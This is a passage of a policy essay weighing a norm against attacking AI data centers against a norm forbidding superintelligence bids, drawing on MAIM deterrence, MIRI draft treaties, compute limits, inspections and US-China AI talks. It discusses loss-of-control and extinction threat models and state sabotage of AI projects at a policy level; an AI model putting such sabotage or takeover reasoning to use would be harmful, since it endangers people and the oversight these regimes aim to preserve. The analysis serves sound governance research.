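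Yudkowsky sets a stricter standard for lawful force. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he condemned the attack. He argued that laws and treaties differ from private violence because people can live with force if they know what will provoke it, can avoid provoking it, and have to worry about only a short list of authorities. He added that attacking one person or company would not save anyone, because competitors would buy the chips and carry on.

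The same reasoning counts against much of MAIM. A state that wrecks one foreign project while others continue, including its own, barely reduces the danger of extinction. A published escalation ladder would make sabotage more predictable, but any state with good enough hackers could still decide for itself when to attack. A coalition whose members had accepted the ban themselves would come closer to Yudkowsky's standard.

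### Who has to refrain

The two arguments would forbid different projects and allow different states to enforce the rule.

| | Balance-of-power argument | Extinction argument |
|---|---|---|
| Main objection to a bid | One state could dominate the others | Superintelligence would probably kill everyone |
| Who must refrain | Any state trying to pull decisively ahead | Every state and company |
| A joint project by the major powers | Could be acceptable | Forbidden while nobody knows how to control the result |
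| Who may use force | Any state whose survival is at risk | A coalition that obeys the same ban |

The division is imperfect, because Hendrycks and Khoja fear loss of control as well as domination. Still, the deterrence they propose targets a rival that acts alone. Oscar Delaney explains in his analysis for IAPS that the United States and China could both continue to advance under such a regime, each deterred from racing ahead by the other's threat of sabotage.

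Barnett and Scher worry that this would leave a gap, because states might restrain themselves enough to avoid provoking a rival and still build an AI whose goals conflicted with human ones. For anyone who mainly fears extinction, two governments advancing side by side toward superintelligence would be only somewhat better than one racing ahead.

The extinction argument closes that gap by placing stricter limits on the countries that would have to enforce it. Under the balance-of-power version, the United States could keep its AI industry as long as it did not try to escape its rivals' reach. Under the extinction version, it would have to stop its own companies before it had any standing to stop China's.

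### From wrongdoing to force

Even if most governments agreed that superintelligence bids were illegitimate, they would still have to settle who decides whether a bid has taken place and what others may do about it. States often break rules on trade or human rights, and other governments usually respond with protests, sanctions or lawsuits. Hardly anyone thinks a violation entitles every disapproving state to bomb the violator.

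Self-defense is meant to bridge this gap, but it applies to only part of the escalation ladder. Most cyber sabotage would probably fall short of a use of force, according to the Lieber Institute's summary of Corn and Jensen's work, so the plea has little relevance to the cyberattacks preferred under MAIM. It is relevant mainly to missile strikes, where it would probably fail because a superintelligence bid is unlikely to count as an armed attack, even an imminent one.

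A norm against bids could still affect how other governments reacted to an attack. They might overlook a corrupted training run but condemn a missile that killed technicians. In the earlier model, the norm lowered S from 100 to 10 for a strike on a recognized bid, which is an optimistic assumption. If S fell only to 60, the chance of an attack would be 0.40. That would be too low to restore deterrence, although the bidder would have little to gain by going ahead.

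Governments would probably be more willing to excuse sabotage if they had agreed beforehand on who could act and when. That is why the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes when force would be acceptable. Without such an agreement, the attacker both makes the accusation and decides whether it justifies an attack.

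### Vague definitions and pretexts

An attacker can abuse a norm more easily when nobody agrees on what it forbids. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that superintelligence has no standard definition. He uses the word to mean an AI better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans combined. A system could fall short of that and still meet the definition in the Future of Life Institute's statement, which is an AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

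In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues for global safety standards. He avoids the terms "AGI" and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) because they "mean so many things to so many people", but he predicts that software will meet almost any reasonable definition of either by the end of 2027 unless there is a serious effort to prevent it. If he is right, a norm phrased simply as "do not build superintelligence" would soon prohibit the ordinary business plans of several large companies.

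Evidence of intent would not help much to distinguish developers that are bidding for superintelligence from those that are not. Bourgon says most of the leading labs are on record as trying to build it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Altman has discussed doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. A hostile government could present such remarks as admissions of a bid. If nearly every leading developer qualifies as a bidder, the attacker can choose its target for other reasons, such as damaging a competitor's economy.

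Intelligence recursion is a better test because it describes something a developer does. MIRI lists seven conditions that a red line should meet for deterrence to work, and three concern the line itself: a state should be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, others should be able to monitor it, and the deterring state should be able to explain it clearly. "Fully autonomous AI research" is fairly easy to explain. But a company could leave a few people nominally in charge of an almost automatic process, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether those people made any real decisions.

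Developers may already be near that boundary. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, wrote to the prime minister that companies "are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (letter read out by the prime minister, transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute was highly uncertain whether AI could go on to build more capable AI without any human involvement. A government looking for a pretext could cite the first finding and omit the uncertainty.

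Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness by comparing red lines to law, which uses words such as "reasonable" and still constrains behavior. That works in domestic law because a court hears both sides before imposing a penalty. States have no comparable body to decide whether a data center is running a recursion, and a state planning a strike cannot wait for an appeal. In 2003 the American government justified invading Iraq largely by citing weapons programs that investigators later could not find. Whether officials were dishonest or mistaken, the norm against such weapons helped them make a false case.

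The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the same Perry World House collection, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how advanced their rivals are or where their rivals' red lines lie. She argues that quick, open development could be safer than a long period of uncertainty. But her argument depends on openness, which a race would not guarantee. A norm against bids could make the uncertainty worse if it persuaded developers to hide their progress. Two of the signals she suggests, published test results and visible use of computing power, would also help a developer refute a false accusation.

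### Double standards

Under MAIM, the states most likely to bid for superintelligence are also the ones that punish bids. In MIRI's analysis, the United States and China deter each other. Mazarr notes that the original proposal combines deterrence with competitiveness, by which he means making sure that others do not reach superintelligence first. An American president who followed both parts of that advice would find it hard to convince Beijing that superintelligence bids were wrong in principle.

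The proposal is at least symmetrical, since it gives China as much reason to sabotage an American bid as it gives the United States to sabotage a Chinese one. Trying to keep up with a rival also differs from trying to leave it defenseless, although laboratories pursuing either aim may look the same from outside.

A rival's superintelligence project can threaten a country's survival even if that country has similar ambitions. Those ambitions matter more if the country attacks the project and claims to be enforcing a norm on behalf of everyone. If the attacker says it was in danger, third countries will ask how serious the danger was. If it says its rival broke a rule, they will also ask whether the attacker keeps that rule, and the attacker's S will depend partly on the answer.

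If the leading country bombs the runner-up and then continues its own work, it may stop a genuine bid, but it also removes the only rival that could have stopped the leader. This increases the danger that one state will dominate the rest, so other countries have no reason to excuse the attack, even on balance-of-power grounds. According to the study of preventive attack, attacks to protect a monopoly are also the more likely kind. To distinguish itself from such a country, an attacker could suspend its own project or open it to inspectors before threatening anyone.

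The same suspicion falls on countries that are behind. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defense think tank, argues that China trails in foundation models (the large general-purpose systems that other AI products run on) and in the hardware for them. It concludes that "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up," would benefit Beijing. NIPP compares this to German conduct under the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control. Many Americans would see a Chinese campaign to stigmatize superintelligence as Dulles's generation saw the Stockholm petition, and some would be right to suspect the motive even if the warning was sound.

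Des Browne, the former defence secretary who wrote for RUSI, proposes avoiding most of this by having Britain first prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil, then assemble a coalition to prohibit it everywhere. He doesn't mention force. Accusations from countries that had already given up superintelligence would be more believable than accusations from the United States or China, which lead the race. Most of these countries could do little damage to an American or Chinese project, but they could refuse to trade with it and could influence whether others excused an attack on it.

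### A norm that works without threats

A strong norm might stop a bid before any foreign government had to consider sabotage. Companies depend on investors, employees, customers and local governments, all of whom can withdraw their support. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* predicts that regulation would delay AI research only a little, but that social pressure could delay it a lot if people came to see the work as shameful. It describes how vivid failures of ordinary AI systems could lead to religious condemnation and a loss of support among investors.

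In the model, a strong norm against strikes left the chance of attack at 0.20, and a bid was then worth 54. Let D be what the bidder loses to domestic and commercial pressure, such as canceled investment or the resignation of its best researchers. If D is more than 54, the bidder does not bid, even though the threat of attack is weak. A smaller D still lowers the chance of attack needed for deterrence, which falls from 0.43 to about 0.30 when D is 30. An attacker unsure how others would react would then need only about a 23 percent chance that they would recognize the bid and excuse the attack, down from 52 percent.

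Human cloning is an encouraging precedent because most scientists avoid it without any threat of attack. But cloning a person offers little profit and no military advantage. The largest American technology companies still spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing clusters, so investors' disapproval of superintelligence has evidently not yet hurt them much. A government could also take over a project that private investors had abandoned. Disapproval would probably work better on companies in open societies than on a secret state program, and a country where it was strong might fall behind one where it was weak.

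Law can reinforce the stigma, depending on how legislators write it. If a ban only imposed fines after a system had caused harm, a rich developer could treat the fines as a business expense. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports criticism of the 2025 statement from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the main author of America's AI Action Plan. Ball objected that any concrete policy for carrying out the statement "would not feel nice to sign". His point also applies to a norm that relies on domestic pressure, because a government would eventually have to inspect or close somebody's laboratory.

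Whether the norm can work without threats depends partly on the reason people give for it. If leaders believe that superintelligence would kill them too, they have little wish to build it, and *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* predicts that most of them would support a treaty out of fear for their own lives. Force would be needed only against the few who were not persuaded. The balance-of-power argument, that whoever gets superintelligence first may rule the rest, gives leaders as much reason to make a bid as to condemn a rival's. A norm based only on that argument would need to be backed by threats for as long as leaders believed the argument.

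### How far the norm has spread

Public support for a norm against superintelligence is broad but recent. The initial signatories of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement included Prince Harry, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among them and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

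The Stockholm petition of 1950 gathered about seven thousand times as many names as the statement has, yet the US government still campaigned against the nuclear taboo. The statement also faces informed opposition. Ball argued against a ban in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a debate with Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has voiced a concern close to the one behind the norm. On November 30, 2026, he warned that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a dangerous tipping point, and called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to negotiate during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. People should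 be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told the parliamentary committee that some people in the leading labs had said intervention was needed. He called his proposals the start of a conversation. They would not prohibit superintelligence, and a state that kept its AI under firm control could satisfy the first guardrail while using that AI to dominate everyone else. Independent checks would make it easier to recognize a runaway recursion. But the four guardrails don't mention penalties, so a government that sabotaged a rival's recursion could cite Burnham's principle as a reason for alarm but would need another source of permission for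 the sabotage.

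## Can the two norms coexist?

The two norms conflict only when the facility under attack is also the site of a superintelligence bid. Any permission to sabotage such a bid would have to be an exception to the norm against strikes. States could hold both norms if they agreed which attacks to forbid and which to allow as enforcement. That distinction could depend on the target, the means, who authorizes the attack, or the circumstances.

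A hypothetical case helps compare the two norms. An American company runs a campus of 100,000 AI chips, most of which serve banks and hospitals. Chinese intelligence learns that the company has moved a third of the chips to an internal project. An informant adds that the project's AI systems are designing their successors with almost no human help, which would be an intelligence recursion. The company says it is testing a product. The case would be much the same if the company were Chinese and the intelligence service American.

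### Drawing the line by target

States could protect ordinary AI services and withdraw the protection from any site that hosts a bid for superintelligence. MAIM's proposals for remote data centers and inspections fit this approach because they would help rivals target only destabilizing projects. Hendrycks and Khoja expect stabilizing measures to turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence.

Building the campus far from cities puts fewer neighbors at risk, but it doesn't protect patients a thousand miles away whose doctors depend on its servers. To protect them, the company would have to do its AI research at a different site from the one that serves hospitals. An observer can learn little from the building about which work is done there, because hospital services and AI research can run on the same chips, and an operator can switch a chip from one to the other.

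China alone would decide whether the campus had lost its protection, relying on the informant and whatever else its spies had found. It could act the same day. If it was wrong, it would have attacked a protected facility and perhaps endangered patients for nothing. The United States could try to prevent the mistake by admitting inspectors, but it might turn them away simply to protect military or commercial secrets, so a refusal would be weak evidence that the campus had lost its protection.

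The rule also gives a bidder a reason to keep serving hospitals from the same campus as its superintelligence project, using them as cover. States could respond by protecting only companies that separate the two kinds of work, but an honest company that combined them to save money would then lose its protection too.

### Drawing the line by means

A rule about weapons would be easier to apply, because observers can see that a missile has hit a campus without knowing what the campus was doing. States would treat physical strikes as shameful whatever the target and tolerate lesser sabotage, as under the narrow version of the norm. This fits MAIM fairly well, since *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed it, says physical strikes will probably be unnecessary.

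China could then try to corrupt the suspected project but not bomb it. Chinese officials would again decide alone, and they could act as soon as their hackers had access. If they were mistaken, the company would lose some work, provided the damage stayed inside the internal project. On a shared campus it might spread, since a cyberattack on the cooling system could stop the hospitals' servers just as a missile could. States could address this by forbidding physical damage and the loss of public services, whatever the method. But outsiders often could not tell whether an attack had caused a failure, so the rule would be somewhat less clear.

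Lesser sabotage may also fail, since the company could restore a saved version of its model. China would then have to choose, when its fear was greatest, between breaking the norm against strikes and letting the recursion continue.

The rule does little to support the norm against superintelligence bids. If states tolerate lesser sabotage of any AI project, ordinary companies gain no protection by staying out of the race. If states tolerate it only against bids, someone has to determine which projects are bids, and the rule then depends on the same hidden facts as a rule about targets.

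### Drawing the line by authority

States could instead forbid any country to attack unilaterally and leave enforcement to a coalition. In 2023, for example, Yudkowsky proposed that the signatories of a moratorium enforce it with airstrikes. According to MIRI, the proposal's main assumption is that AI progress passes through a level where others can detect it, and that stopping a project there prevents smarter-than-human AI.

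Two detailed drafts have followed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its writers offer it as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which shares much of the first draft's text but gives the United States and China more control.

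The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could test for that safely, so both drafts limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Governments would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and developers would have to report smaller runs in advance if they exceeded 10²². Under the treaty, anyone who broke these limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated intentions.

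This makes a vague question precise, but the limit is strict. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover the training of models that companies had already released by then.

| | Draft treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others later |
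| Vote needed to inspect a suspected site | Majority, with no veto | Consensus |
| Time allowed to open the site | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who may use force | Any member with credible evidence | Any member with credible evidence |
| When the council reviews the use of force | Afterward | Afterward |

A government that suspected a violation would normally begin by questioning the accused state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. The council could then send inspectors. If it found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the drafts call "Protective Actions". These range from cyber operations and the seizure of chips to military attacks on AI hardware.

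Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker has to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. It should also limit harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", so the campus's hospitals could not rely on much protection.

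Despite the council, both drafts let a single member attack without a vote if it has credible evidence. The members would have agreed in advance on what justifies an attack, but each would decide for itself whether those conditions had been met.

Under the MIRI agreement, the United States could therefore veto an inspection of the campus but not a Chinese attack on it. China would find it easier to justify bombing the campus than to get permission to inspect it, and it could present the veto as a sign of guilt. Under the draft treaty, eight of fifteen votes would be enough to send inspectors, even if the United States objected. But both countries would have to approve the choice of inspectors, so the United States could delay the inspection unless they had already agreed on a list.

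Scher and colleagues spell out the use of force, which similar agreements leave implicit, because they consider the threat essential to making states comply. They also think that stating the conditions openly makes the threat clearer and harder to abuse. They set deadlines in hours and days, hoping that governments will wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its safety requires.

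If China attacked and was wrong, the council could impose the same penalties on it as on a state that had built AI illegally. The listed penalties do not include compensation. If a two-member council also needed consensus to impose penalties, China could block any against itself. Both drafts also forbid members to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions, but an American president would be unlikely to call an attack measured if American hospitals had lost service.

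A stricter rule would require a council vote before any use of force. This would prohibit unilateral attacks, but it would also protect the two leading AI powers almost completely. A council of the United States and China could not authorize an attack on either country without that country's consent. A larger council might authorize an attack over American objections, but few governments would be willing to bomb the United States.

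Collective authority is more plausible against a weaker state, such as North Korea in Yudkowsky's example. Both drafts would allow force against countries that never joined. A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked after leaving. A country outside the agreement would have little reason to see an attack on it as law enforcement.

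### Drawing the line by circumstance

Another rule would protect AI facilities in both peace and war, except in a declared emergency. Both drafts contain the beginnings of such a rule. Members should normally try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council before using force, but they may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The clause does not define an emergency.

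A recursion would always be urgent. If AI research were moving ten times as fast as usual, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, two months' worth of ordinary progress could happen during the five days for an answer and one day for access. Any government that feared a recursion could therefore declare an emergency, so the exception would cover nearly every case in which the rule might have restrained it.

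An emergency clause could instead begin with a pause in training. The If Anyone Builds It draft would let an international agency halt a training run if monitoring revealed worrying behavior. The agency's director could also change technical limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the changes would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them.

At the campus, such a clause would let China declare an emergency and demand that the company switch off the suspect third of its chips while inspectors traveled there. The other chips would keep serving banks and hospitals. If China's suspicion was wrong, the company would lose several days' work on the internal project, but nobody would have damaged anything.

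The United States would have to agree to the pause, and it might not. A bidder could use the warning to copy its model to another site, and a public demand could turn into an ultimatum that neither government could easily back down from. If the United States refused, China would still have to decide alone whether to strike, although other governments would at least have seen the refusal.

In wartime the same rule would protect even data centers that were helping an army fight, which goes further than current law. Governments at war would probably insist on a second exception for these data centers.

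### Proving that no forbidden work is under way

Unless states tolerate lesser sabotage of everyone, they need to distinguish an intelligence recursion from ordinary AI work. It is hard for an innocent company to show that no recursion is happening anywhere on its premises.

The superpowers faced a similar problem in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept, not on a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. An AI agreement could likewise end up covering only the activities that are easiest to detect.

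Both drafts rely on continuous monitoring because a large cluster could finish a forbidden run within hours. Governments would have to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would need two years to reach the banned total of 10²⁴ operations. If the campus had 100,000 H100s running at half speed, it could reach that total in less than six hours. Inspectors who arrived 24 hours after a council vote might find only traces of the run.

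The draft treaty therefore provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The agency could also rerun a job at its own facility to check that the operator had described it honestly. If none of this gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off.

These methods mainly detect training, but much of the work in a recursion might be inference, which means running existing models. From outside, AI systems writing research code could look much like AI systems answering questions from hospitals. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling inference would take more invasive measures, and they want to halt AI progress before models can do much of the research themselves. AI's role in building new models has grown recently, which makes stopping in time harder.

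Both drafts also restrict research into better AI methods. Scher and colleagues think governments could track many of the researchers, because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They also propose protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum. But a recursion replaces researchers with AI systems, so fewer people could report it.

Better methods would also weaken the limit on operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the permitted amount today would fit under the limit in about two years. If a recursion made progress ten times faster, the model would fit in about two and a half months.

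Even accurate detection could lead to many false accusations. Suppose that five campuses in a hundred are running a recursion, and that spies flag 90% of those and 10% of the innocent ones. They would flag about 14 campuses, nine or ten of them innocent. A second, independent check of the flagged campuses, with the same accuracy, would leave about five suspects, four of them guilty. Requiring an inspection before any attack could therefore prevent most mistakes, if there were time for one.

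Inspections also create a risk for the state that admits them. Daley cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access needed to check compliance can expose weaknesses that an adversary might exploit later. This objection is especially serious under MAIM, because an inspector who learned how the campus was powered and cooled would also know how to disable it. Under the MIRI agreement, the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both Washington and Beijing.

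Chips that use cryptography to confirm how their owners have used them, without revealing the training process, could reduce this problem. Daley also considers a more modest bargain in which countries remain free to carry out large training runs but declare them and accept some monitoring. This would reduce the risk of surprise, but a country that expected a lasting and decisive lead would have little reason to agree.

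### Whether a taboo can have exceptions

An exception does not necessarily weaken a norm. The nuclear taboo has lasted for decades even though it allows retaliation. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war, but many states joined on the condition that they could answer a gas attack in kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention later removed that option.

Recursive AI self-improvement at a datacenter campus would be much harder to prove than a nuclear or gas attack. An exception for retaliation leaves the main prohibition intact, because nobody has grounds to use it unless someone else breaks the prohibition first. But a government can invoke an exception for suspected superintelligence bids even when nobody is making one.

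A norm with an exception for stopping superintelligence bids would still protect data centers from some attacks. Iran did not claim to be stopping such a bid when it struck the AWS sites in March 2026, so the exception would not have covered those strikes. The norm would do much less to restrain a government frightened of a rival's project. It might do little more than make that government explain its attack.

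A taboo, as Tannenwald describes it, removes the need for officials to weigh evidence, necessity and proportionality. A rule that requires them to do so may still be a useful norm, but it is not a taboo in this sense.

States could combine the two norms if they found a simple act to prohibit absolutely, such as attacking a site under continuous inspection. Other governments can learn fairly easily whether a state has admitted inspectors. The Security Council's unanimous condemnation of the Osirak raid suggests that even an attacker's friends may object when the target has cooperated. Sites without inspectors would be protected only by a weaker norm that allows exceptions.

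The United States could then protect the campus from attack by opening it to inspectors. If it refused, China could cite the refusal as grounds for sabotage, and other governments would recognize a refusal more readily than they would recognize recursive self-improvement. In the earlier model, the threat of sabotage deterred only if the attacker had a slightly better than even chance of such recognition. But under this rule, a company that refused inspection to protect ordinary secrets might look guilty, and a bidder for superintelligence that fooled its inspectors would be safe from attack.

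### Talks between the United States and China

During a dispute over the campus, Washington and Beijing would need a quick way to communicate, and in 2026 they began to build one. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On May 19 China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Both governments want to keep AI from third parties, so this first aim is easier to agree on than restraint toward each other.

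By late September, China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to the United States. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to hold another round of the dialogue in November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. New Vision's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) nevertheless described the summit as "short on breakthroughs".

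The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A shared term could help a norm against superintelligence bids if both governments meant the same thing by it. If officials use it to mean AI in general, supporters of the norm will need another word.

Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported on November 11 that Bessent had announced a new US-China dialogue on AI (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Its Chinese-language report quotes him as saying that the talks are meant to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. Either side could use a direct channel to promptly warn the other of a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed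 out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

A channel for warnings is a much smaller step than the mutual pledge against attacks that Mazarr proposed. It is closer to the transparency and confidence-building that Scher and colleagues recommend as first steps. It could still prevent some mistakes if the two governments also used it to ask questions. China could ask about the campus before acting on an informant's report. If one of the company's training runs failed, the United States could ask whether China was responsible before retaliating. Neither government would have to believe the other's answer, but each would have a little more time to check it.

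The channel could also clash with the norm against bids. Suppose the American government learned that AI research on the campus really was running out of control. It would be using the channel properly if it warned China, but it would also be admitting to a recursion, and a strong norm against bids could then excuse a Chinese attack. Washington would have a reason to keep quiet unless the norm called for more leniency toward a government that gave warning and stopped the project than toward one that hid the problem.
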